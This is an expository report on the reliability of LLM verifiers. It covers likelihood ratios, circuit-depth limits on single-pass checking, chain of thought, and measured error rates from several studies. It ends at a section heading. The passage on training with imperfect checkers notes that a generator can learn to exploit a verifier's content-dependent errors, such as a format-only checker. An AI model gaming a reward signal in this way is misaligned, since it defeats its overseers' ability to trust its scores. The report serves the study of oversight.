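# Why an AI verifier with the generator's computational limits gives unreliable scores, and how splitting a claim into parts can help

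## What a verifier does and what its score is worth

In work on large language models, a verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer is correct without being given the correct answer. The model that produced the answer is the generator. One model can fill both roles. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the same fifteen models answered questions and judged the answers. The paper treats a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a response and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Other verifiers return a number that represents confidence. Either output is a score, and a request that returns one score is a verification call.

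Developers use such scores because bug reports and new proofs, unlike maths benchmarks, don't come with answers, and human checking is slow. There is also some reason to expect the scores to be useful, since checking is often easier than solving. Zhou and colleagues mention factorisation, where a quick multiplication confirms factors that took far longer to find. But Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that some tasks are easy to solve and hard to verify. Verification is doubtful when the verifier can do no more computation than the generator and the claim rests on a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. One proposed remedy is to split the claim into parts, check each part in a separate call and combine the verdicts.

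### From tokens to a verdict

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network over the text so far is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Within a pass, the network can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that in the Transformer, the standard architecture, results from the network's late layers can get back to its early layers only through the written text. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass can hold therefore has to go through the text. The paper measures these steps by circuit depth, a count of operations that must follow one another.

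A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer, which later passes take as input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to systems that spend extra computing power on such intermediate steps.

Venktesh and colleagues distinguish discriminative verifiers, which assign a score directly, from generative ones, which write out a critique or judgment. A verifier that answers at once has a single forward pass to reach a verdict, while one that reasons first does much more computation because it runs another pass for every token it writes.

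Experiments also show that reasoning before a verdict helps most when the verdict needs calculation. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which of two responses was better. On the reasoning tasks of a standard test for judges, it was right 77% of the time when it answered at once and 96% when it reasoned first, using about two and a half times the computation. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the gains were concentrated in maths and coding, with small and sometimes negative effects on questions of safety and knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if quick verdicts were limited by too few sequential steps, but these models also learned to reason mainly on maths-like problems, which may explain part of the pattern.

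### What people do with the score

A verifier is most often used for selection, where the generator produces many candidates and the system submits the one with the best score. Selection can help a lot because models often produce a right answer somewhere among many wrong ones. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths questions from a one-billion-parameter model. A randomly chosen answer was right 21% of the time and a majority vote 46%, but a perfect verifier would have reached 77%. This is a small single-author study with a weak model, but much stronger systems could also gain from better selection. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that a perfect verifier, given every run on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2 (a benchmark for AI agents), would solve 98.9% of the tasks.

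In training, the score serves as a reward that makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Because each update averages over many answers, training tolerates some errors that selection does not. When Hou reversed 10% of a perfect checker's verdicts at random, selection lost 43% of its attainable gain and training lost nothing measurable. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance. With both kinds of error at 30%, the best reward during training was 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both were at 5%. The errors in both experiments were random, but a model's errors depend on what the answer contains, and the generator can learn to exploit that. When Hou used a checker that tested only whether the answer had the required format, training kept just 16% of the gain in one run and 30% in the other.

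A score can also decide whether to accept the work of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as repairing software. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. With one attempted repair per issue, a verifier that accepted only repairs scoring above 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt. The share resolved does not count bad repairs blocked, so filtering a single attempt could not raise it. Whether the filter was worth using depends on how much harm a bad repair would do.

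A wrong acceptance is sometimes a serious error. In the system for olympiad mathematics that *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes, the search ends as soon as a proof is accepted, so a wrong acceptance leaves the system with an invalid proof. A wrongly rejected proof can still be accepted later. The system therefore accepts a proof only when all 16 of its judgments agree. When the developers tried requiring only 14 of 16, the share of invalid proofs accepted rose from about 1% to 17%.

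### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

Two numbers describe an accept-or-reject verifier. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Neither is what the user of a score most wants to know, which is how many of the accepted answers are correct. That share is the precision, and it depends on a further number, the share p of all candidates that were correct to begin with:

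precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

In terms of odds, the verifier's own contribution is its likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before verification multiplied by this ratio. With a ratio of 6, odds of 1 to 10 become 6 to 10.

When the ratio is 1, the verdict doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct. The verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so the accepted and rejected groups each have the same proportion of correct answers as the original set. Such a verifier could accept 95% of answers, each with a fluent justification and a stated confidence of 99%, and its user would still learn nothing about which ones are correct.

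Hou's experiment contains two scores of this kind. When half of the verdicts were reversed, the highest-scoring of 32 answers was right 21.1% of the time, against 20.9% for an answer picked blindly. Choosing by the format checker's score gave 21.3%. The checker consistently measured a real property of the response, but among these answers that property had almost nothing to do with correctness.

In this report, a score is unreliable when its likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because a verifier that rejects many correct answers may still have a high ratio. Its acceptances are then informative, even though it would be a poor filter for a single repair.

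The same rule applies to each value of a numerical score. A score of 0.97 is good evidence only if correct answers receive it much more often than wrong ones do. A finer scale can help a little. Kwok and colleagues found that judges giving whole-number scores produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They replaced the single number with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. With twenty score levels instead of one, the verifier ranked a successful run above a failed one in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. The finer scale only preserves some of the information about the run that rounding had discarded.

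The same boundary applies to training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method using the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This difference is zero exactly when the likelihood ratio is 1. In the paper's mathematical model, if the difference is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and noise only slows the decline. If the difference is zero, the share has no systematic trend, and if it is negative, the share rises until wrong answers dominate. In experiments on Python programming tasks with artificial noise added to the reward, training changed direction at the predicted point.

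### The same verifier on hard questions

Suppose that 2% of candidate answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are correct and the verifier accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 1,470 of the 9,800 wrong ones. Of the 1,650 accepted answers, 180 are correct, so the precision is about 11%.

This verifier is not unreliable by the definition above. Its likelihood ratio is 6, and it raised the share of correct answers more than fivefold. If half of the candidates were correct, the same two rates would give a precision of 86%. To reach 90% precision on the hard questions, it would need a ratio of 441, which means accepting only about one in 500 wrong answers. Precision can therefore fall on harder problems even if the verifier is no worse, because the generator is right less often.

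Drawing more candidates does not solve this problem. Iyengar derives the chance that a system succeeds if it submits an accepted candidate at random, and shows that this chance levels off at the verifier's precision as the number of candidates grows. In the example, assuming independent draws, 100 candidates include at least one correct answer 87% of the time, but the submitted answer is correct only 11% of the time.

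*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) documents the effect in practice. Human experts re-examined answers that the verifier had accepted. The more attempts the generator had needed on a question before the verifier accepted anything, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Language models doing the same re-examination understated the problem.

### Why a verifier fails

A verifier may accept wrong answers for at least three reasons, and its false positive rate does not show which are responsible. It may be unable to do the computation that separates a right answer from a wrong one. It may be able to do that computation but make the same mistake as the generator. Or it may respond to style, accepting answers that are long, tidy or placed first. The argument about computational limits concerns only the first reason.

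Judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar looked at about 11,000 wrong answers to competition maths problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Asking more judges then hardly helps. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the likelihood ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On a set of graduate-level science questions, by contrast, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provides about as much evidence as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Using models from different providers may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence*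 (2026) finds that judges' errors are about as correlated across providers as within one. These figures concern mistakes that judges share with one another, but a generator built in the same way presumably shares many of them.

To test the effect of style, Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad out the worse of two responses and checked whether the verdict changed. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 74% of the time when it answered at once and 83% when it reasoned first. If reasoning first also makes a verifier less sensitive to padding, then the rise from 77% to 96% in the earlier comparison cannot all be due to computation that the immediate verdict lacked.

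The causes also overlap. A verifier that cannot carry out a calculation still returns a score, most likely based on how the answer looks or how closely it resembles familiar ones. Measured error rates combine all three causes. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, found that the mistakes of strong generators are harder to detect than those of weak ones. Strong generators may make mistakes too deep in the calculation for the verifier to follow, share more misconceptions with it, or write more convincing wrong answers. Each of these would raise the false positive rate, so telling them apart requires an experiment that lengthens the chain of dependent steps without changing the subject or style.

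## Why one call cannot check a claim that needs many dependent steps

A verification call may contain one forward pass or thousands, depending on whether the verifier reasons before giving its verdict. This difference is often overlooked in arguments that one language model cannot check another's work. Some of these arguments are based on the total number of operations, which reveals little about what a model can verify. Others are based on the number of operations that must run one after another, which does limit what a verifier can check, but only if it answers after a fixed number of passes.

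### The argument from the number of operations

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) starts by counting the operations a model performs. A model represents each of the N tokens it reads as a list of d numbers, and its attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the others, compares every token with every other one. That takes about N²·d operations. The rest of the network adds a term in N·d², which Sikka and Sikka leave out because they expect N to be much larger than d. The total depends on the prompt's length, not its content. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on each 17-token prompt they gave it, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation.

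According to Sikka and Sikka's theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. They mean that it will give a wrong answer, or a right one by accident. Their proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965), which guarantees that a computer with substantially more time can solve some problems that it could not solve with less. They conclude that a model will fail at any task that needs more than N²·d operations.

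A corollary extends the theorem to verification. Suppose one agent solves a problem that takes at least n³ steps, and another checks the solution. The checker is also a language model, so it has the same limit of N²·d. Sikka and Sikka argue that it cannot check the solution accurately, because a reliable check would also take at least n³ steps. They add that checking is often harder than solving. Their example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. A verifier that confirmed a route was the shortest by comparing it with all the others would have to go through (n − 1)!/2 routes, about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities.

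### Where the count goes wrong

N²·d is the amount of computation in one forward pass, which produces only one token, so a longer response involves more computation. Hillel Wayne, who writes about software and formal methods, made this objection in a comment on the discussion site Lobsters. He pointed out that a processor also does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle but can still sort a list. He added that with enough predictions a model could solve any problem that a computer can solve. That holds only for an idealised model that makes no mistakes and never runs out of room to write. The theorem is stated for whole responses, and even for agents, which can call a model many times and run ordinary programs, but its proof fails for responses because it counts the computation in only one forward pass.

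It also fails for a single pass. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only if N is larger than d. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and d = 3,000, one pass has about 3 billion operations, while a task with n = 900 that takes n³ steps needs 729 million. Matrix multiplication, which Sikka and Sikka offer as a task beyond the limit, needs an even smaller share of the available operations. Two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so writing them out takes at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is already more than n³. One pass has too few operations only when a task needs many steps compared with the length of the text that describes it.

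One task of that kind is to list every string of length k that n tokens can form. There are n^k of them, so for moderately large n and k no model or other program could write them all out. Computing the number n^k, however, takes only k − 1 multiplications. Sikka and Sikka claim that a model cannot work out this number either, but they have mistaken the number of steps in one obvious method, listing and counting the strings, for the number the task requires.

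The time-hierarchy theorem proves that hard problems exist by constructing artificial ones, but it does not show that any particular problem is hard. The obvious way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ steps, yet *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives about n^2.37 for the best known method. Similarly, a standard method can confirm the shortest tour of 20 cities without checking all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. It builds up the best partial route through each subset of the cities, which takes about n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or some 420 million for 20. That is less than a two-hundredth of the operations that Sikka and Sikka measured for a 17-token prompt. This method also becomes impractical with a few hundred cities. Most computer scientists believe that the time any exact method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n, but nobody has proved it.

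### Checking can cost less than solving

Wayne also objects that Sikka and Sikka confuse the amount of computation needed to solve a problem with the amount needed to check a solution. For many problems, the best known method takes exponential time, but checking a solution takes only polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Matrix multiplication, Sikka and Sikka's own example, shows how little computation a check can take. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test the claim without multiplying A by B. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) describes a version in which the verifier picks a random vector x of zeros and ones, multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times x. If C is correct,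 the two sides always agree, because A(Bx) = (AB)x. The test takes three products of a matrix and a vector, each requiring about n² steps.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. With x = (0, 1), Bx is (6, 8) and A(Bx) is (22, 50), but Cx is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects the claim. With x = (1, 0), A(Bx) and Cx are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error.

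A wrong product passes one such test at most half the time. Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong. The difference between the two sides in row i equals the error in that entry times x_j, plus terms that don't involve x_j. Whatever the other coordinates of x are, at most one of the two possible values of x_j can make this difference zero. Twenty independent tests therefore have a false positive rate below one in a million. Their true positive rate is 1, so the likelihood ratio is above a million. For n = 1,000, the twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the obvious way takes a billion. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) describes a running time of about n² as essentially the best possible.

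This refutes the claim that a reliable check needs n³ steps, but it does not make checking fast in general. The speedup depends on randomness. According to *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, nobody in 2018 knew a check without randomness that took about n² steps. A recent preprint, *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026), claims that for matrices of real numbers, the time for such a check grows with the same power of n as the time for the multiplication. The speedup also depends on the kind of arithmetic. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) notes that products seem much harder to check when addition replaces multiplication and taking the minimum replaces addition. Such products arise in finding shortest paths through a network, which is another of Sikka and Sikka's examples.

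The travelling-salesman problem includes both easy and hard checks. To check that a route is 4,200 km long, the verifier only has to add up n distances. The same sum can confirm that some route of at most 4,200 km exists, once somebody supplies one. But nothing in a route shows that no shorter one exists, and nobody knows a quick general way to find out. Sikka and Sikka are right that this last check is hard, and Wayne's point about problems with quick checks doesn't cover it. The difficulty has little to do with language models, since an ordinary program would face it too.

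Sikka and Sikka also believe that the limit applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, though they call this an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each step still performs only N²·d operations, and the calculation may need more. But a chain can divide the calculation into steps that each fit into one pass. Their other reason is that the models' token budget is far smaller than many complex tasks require. They cite work by researchers at Apple in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The point about the budget is sound, but it implies that the limit depends on the number of tokens. Sikka and Sikka also concede that several models working together can do more than one model can, which is hard to reconcile with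 a theorem that covers agents.

### How deep one forward pass goes

Counting operations also ignores whether they run in parallel or in sequence. A forward pass contains far more operations than the 20-city problem needs, but most of them run in parallel, so they can't be used for a calculation whose steps must run in sequence. The limit on sequential steps is a stronger argument than the operation count.

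Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine some bits into one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each of which may read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) calls such circuits shallow. Shallow circuits can still count, sort, multiply, divide and add up a long list of numbers. They can also multiply matrices, since each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products.

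One forward pass of a transformer is a shallow circuit. Within a layer, every position computes weighted sums over the positions before it and applies fixed formulas to the results. This requires adding and multiplying numbers with few digits, which shallow circuits can do. The circuit's total depth is the sum of the layers' depths, and the number of layers is fixed, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

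He and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. It assumes that the number of digits the model keeps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier proofs treat a long sum as if the model rounded it only at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. Whether the result still holds for floating-point numbers with logarithmically growing precision, rounded after each addition, is an open question. For numbers with a constant number of digits, Li and colleagues prove the tighter limit that a forward pass can do no more than a shallow circuit without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that such a circuit cannot compute whether a long list contains an even number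 of ones.

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. They fix a maximum depth and a maximum size, the latter as a power of the input length n, and consider every circuit within those bounds:

ceiling = the highest value, over all permitted circuits C, of Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)]

Here x is an input drawn from a given distribution, y(x) is its correct answer, and r is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. The bounds have to be fixed first, because for any single input length a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

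Their Lemma 2.3 applies the ceiling to any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times, possibly with shallow processing in between. Each run is a shallow circuit. Shallow circuits can also assemble the next prompt, which only requires copying, and draw a token from the model's probabilities, which requires sums and comparisons. A fixed number of shallow circuits chained together is still shallow, so the procedure's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for some fixed depth and size, however the model was trained. The lemma covers a verifier that answers immediately and a majority vote among nine such verifiers, since nine is a fixed number and the vote needs only a few gates.

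### Sixty-four shuffles of five cards

The lemma becomes informative when somebody can work out the ceiling. He and colleagues work it out for a problem about combining permutations, which is easiest to picture with cards. Five cards start in the order A B C D E, and a list gives 64 shuffles to perform in sequence. The generator makes a bare claim that the cards end up in the order C E A D B, without showing any of the orders in between.

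The order of the shuffles matters. Suppose one shuffle moves the first card to third place and another moves the third card to the end. In that order, they turn A B C D E into B C A D E and then B C D E A. In the opposite order, they produce A B D E C and then B D A E C. A verifier therefore cannot just count how often each shuffle occurs in the list.

All 64 shuffles in the example are even, meaning that an even number of two-card swaps can produce each one. Even shuffles can lead to only 60 of the 120 possible orders. This restriction removes a shortcut. If the list could also contain odd shuffles, a shallow circuit could count them to determine whether the final order is an even or odd rearrangement, and then reject about half of all wrong claims without tracking the cards. With only even shuffles, no partial information of this kind is easy to compute.

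If a shallow circuit could check bare claims about the final order, we could use it to build a shallow circuit that finds the order. We would run 60 copies of the checker in parallel, giving each the same list of shuffles but a different one of the 60 possible orders as the claim. Exactly one order is right, so exactly one copy would accept, and a few more gates could identify which one. The combined circuit would be about 60 times as large as the checker but only slightly deeper, so it would still be shallow. Therefore, if no shallow circuit can find the final order, none can check a bare claim about it.

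Nobody has proved that shallow circuits cannot solve the shuffle problem. The argument assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Such a circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 64 shuffles in six rounds. Barrington showed in the 1980s that the shuffle problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if shallow circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. Theorists generally expect the two classes to differ, but the question is open. He et al. assume a slightly stronger version, that every family of shallow circuits fails at all sufficiently large lengths. Under this assumption, their Lemma C.3 shows that a shallow circuit's accuracy on random lists of n even shuffles is at most 1/60 + 1/n^k, for any chosen k, once n is large enough, where 1/60 is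 the success rate of blind guessing.

A shallow circuit cannot do even slightly better than guessing. The proof disguises the list by inserting a random shuffle and its reversal between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, then merging each inserted shuffle with the original shuffle beside it. The new list consists of random shuffles but has the same overall effect, apart from known shuffles at the two ends that are easy to undo. A circuit that did slightly better than guessing on random lists would therefore do so on any list once it was disguised. Running many disguised versions in parallel and comparing the results would turn this small advantage into near certainty without making the circuit much deeper. The result would be a shallow circuit that solves the full problem, which the assumption rules out.

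An earlier theorem by Miles and Viola (2013), from which Lemma C.3 can also be derived, is more directly relevant to a verifier. If TC0 differs from NC1, then for long lists a shallow circuit cannot distinguish lists that lead to one particular order from random lists. So a shallow verifier accepts a claimed order about as often when the list leads to it as when the list is random, and 59 out of 60 random lists lead to a different order. Its true positive rate and false positive rate are therefore nearly equal. Unless it accepts almost nothing, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and its score is unreliable.

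### How far the example generalises

Turning a checker into a solver by running a copy on every possible answer works as long as the number of possible answers grows no faster than a power of the input length. A yes-or-no question needs only two copies. The method fails for factorisation. A shallow circuit can multiply two claimed factors and compare the result with the original number, but a circuit that tried every possible factor of a 300-digit number in parallel would be impossibly large. He et al. write that when a chain of thought provides only its final conclusion, any shallow verifier of that conclusion would also be a shallow solver. That claim is too broad, because it holds when there are few possible conclusions but not when the conclusion is itself easy to test, as a pair of factors is.

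However, having many possible answers doesn't make a claim easy to check. Suppose a claim gives the result of squaring a number a million times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large fixed number each time. Li and colleagues use a version of this task as an example of one that seems to require serial computation. Nobody knows how to confirm the result with a shallow computation when given only the result.

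The ceiling also depends on which inputs the verifier receives. If nearly every list contains at most three shuffles that move any cards, a shallow circuit can pick out those three and combine them. He and colleagues show that the ceiling is then close to 1, even though any shallow circuit still fails on some lists. A problem that is hard in the worst case can therefore be easy on almost all the inputs that come up. But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. On a related problem where the ceiling is 1, the small models that He and colleagues trained to answer without a chain got only a quarter of long inputs right.

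From the theorem, the theory predicts that a fixed-depth verifier's accuracy must fall to chance on sufficiently long lists, but the length at which this happens has to be measured for each network. There is nothing special about 64. A network with more layers can follow more shuffles in a single pass, and in one of He and colleagues' experiments, a small eight-layer network trained for the task followed about 110.

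### What a chain of thought changes

A verifier that writes a chain of thought before its verdict can make more passes for a claim that needs more steps. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates, whatever the circuit's depth, if it takes T steps of chain of thought. This holds for any T that grows polynomially with the input length. The limit on dependent steps therefore grows with T instead of being fixed by the transformer's depth.

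The construction orders the gates so that each one comes after the gates whose outputs it needs. The model writes each gate's output as one token. The token's position information encodes the type of the next gate and which two earlier values that gate combines. Attention fetches those values, the rest of the layer computes the AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result. Later passes can read that result like any other token, however deep in the circuit it came from. For the cards, the chain is the current order after each shuffle. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next shuffle, so a few hundred tokens would cover all 64 shuffles.

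A very short chain doesn't help, at least in theory. Li and colleagues show that a model remains within the limits of a shallow circuit if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The number of possible chains then grows only polynomially, so a shallow circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the one consistent with the model's own behaviour, much as the 60 copies tried every final order.

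The chain's content matters too. He and colleagues prove that replacing the chain with something unrelated to that content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, lowers accuracy to the ceiling (they call this theorem Necessity). The small models they trained on the shuffle task were right every time with their own chains, but only 1.5% to 1.9% of the time with replaced chains. Blind guessing gives 1.7%. Likewise, when a verifier fills several paragraphs with a standard template before its verdict, the verdict has no more depth behind it than an immediate answer would.

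A related theorem, Depth, covers chains that look like reasoning but that a shallow process could have produced. A model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most the distance between its chains and those of any shallow imitator, where distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of chains. A model that solves 90% of long shuffle problems must therefore write chains that differ from those of every shallow imitator by at least about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also applies to verifiers that draft a critique all at once and polish it in a fixed number of rounds. That process is shallow, so the accuracy of the verdict stays under the ceiling.

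The remaining theorem, Locality, is that a shallow circuit could read the model's final verdict from the finished chain as accurately as the model does. This is because the model produces its verdict in one pass after the chain ends, so all the serial work is in the chain. For the same reason, a shallow verifier can sometimes check a written trace when it could not check the conclusion alone, provided that each step follows from a few earlier ones by a shallow calculation.

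This does not guarantee that real models use their available computation well. Li and colleagues prove that suitable networks exist, allowing a different one for each input length. Training may not find these networks, and a trained model may make a mistake at any step. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, the shuffle problem as a series of rotations of an object. With eight rotations, the model named the right final position in only 29% of cases, even with its full chain of thought.

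### When the verifier has the same limit as the generator

A verifier can have a lower computational limit than the generator even when both are the same model. The generator may reason for thousands of tokens while the verifier answers in one pass, which gives the verifier much less serial computation. If the claim is like the final order of the cards and the list is long enough, then, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1, the verifier's score carries no information and cannot confirm the generator's answer, which may well be right.

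If a question has a single correct answer that the generator can work out within T steps, a verifier with the same ability and the same number of steps can work it out again and compare the two results. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* makes this observation about matrix products, which can always be checked by multiplying and comparing. In such cases the shared limit doesn't prevent checking in principle, but the check may take as much computation as the original answer, and a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the generator will still confirm them.

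When a claim needs more than T steps and has no quicker check, neither the generator nor the verifier can work out the answer, and selection works worst in this case. A generator that can only guess the final order of the cards is right once in 60 attempts on average. Among 300 independent guesses, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, so a perfect verifier would almost always find a correct answer to submit. But a verifier with the same budget as the generator cannot recognise a correct answer if it has no better way to check the claim.

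The generator's limit matters much less for claims that have a quick check, such as the factors of a number. Whether the verifier can check a claim depends on whether the shortest available check fits into the steps it can take. We can estimate the length of that check for a list of shuffles, but nobody knows it for a repair to a large program or an argument in prose. Even for standard collections of competition maths problems, He and colleagues treat the ceiling as unknown.

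## How reliable the scores are when measured

The length of the shortest check is usually unknown, so researchers test verifiers on answers whose correctness they already know and count the mistakes. In nearly all of these experiments, the verifier reads a written-out solution rather than a claim alone, and it usually reasons before giving its verdict, so the limit on a single forward pass does not apply directly. The results show how far users can trust an ordinary score, and some also provide evidence about why scores are unreliable.

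### Hard questions and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest experiment. They had fourteen open models and GPT-4o each answer 4,444 questions 64 times, covering maths, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning in ordinary language. They counted a question as hard if few of the fifteen models' answers to it were right. For each question, every model then judged eight answers from each of the fifteen models, half of them correct where possible. The judging model wrote out its reasoning before giving a single verdict on each answer.

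As the questions got harder, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers, but how often they accepted wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare results, so they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong. In one question, two people each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. One moves a random ball into the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. A small model correctly answered that the two bags end up with the same colours with probability 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

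Suppose a verifier did nothing but solve and compare. Let s be the chance that it solves the question, and m the chance that, when it fails, its wrong answer matches the generator's wrong answer. It accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability (1 − s) × m, so:

likelihood ratio = s / ((1 − s) × m)

A verifier that solves only one question in five would still accept correct answers at five times the rate of wrong ones if its mistakes matched the generator's one time in twenty. If they matched half the time, it would accept correct answers at half the rate of wrong ones, and an acceptance would count against the answer. Matches are common when a question offers only a few options. On hard questions in ordinary-language reasoning, some of which had three options, the average of the true positive and true negative rates fell below the 0.5 that a coin flip would achieve.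 Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the verifier solving the question itself and comparing its answer with the generator's.

Verifiers also missed far more of the errors made by strong generators than by weak ones. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its likelihood ratio would be 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one. With a ratio of 1.2, acceptance raises an answer's chance of being right from 50% to 55%.

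A verifier that worked out its own answer to each question and compared it with the generator's could not easily have a false positive rate of 83%. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct answers. If a verifier solved 70% of the questions correctly, it would accept at most 30% of wrong answers, even if it repeated the generator's mistake every time it failed. This estimate is rough, because the two rates come from partly different questions and the wrong answers tend to come from harder ones. Still, it suggests that these verifiers often followed the generator's argument instead of working out their own.

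In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the probability that their sum is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up the wrong ones. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o's only mistake was that it left out the case where both people pick 2, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted its answer. The verifier did not lack the computation to catch this error, since it had worked out the correct answer when checking the other solution, but one example cannot show how common this is.

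A better problem-solver is usually a better verifier, though not at every level of difficulty. On questions of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's problem-solving ability. On hard maths questions it levelled off at about 0.65 (again averaging the two rates), and on hard questions in the other subjects it hardly rose at all. On easy questions, verification accuracy varied widely even among verifiers that could solve over 90% of the problems.

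A stronger verifier may not be worth paying for when the generator is already strong. Filtering the answers of Qwen2.5-72B raised the share of correct ones by at most about ten percentage points, and GPT-4o was little better as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B. Weaker generators gained more from filtering. On fairly easy maths questions, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between a 9-billion and a 27-billion-parameter model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

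The strongest verifier in the main experiment dates from 2024, and most of the others were not trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen3 that were trained to do so. These accepted fewer wrong answers as questions got easier, which the other models had not done consistently. This would be expected if a verifier solves each question itself and compares answers, because on easier questions it makes fewer mistakes that could match the generator's. But like the other models, the two Qwen3 versions missed more errors when the generator was stronger.

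### When a model checks its own answers

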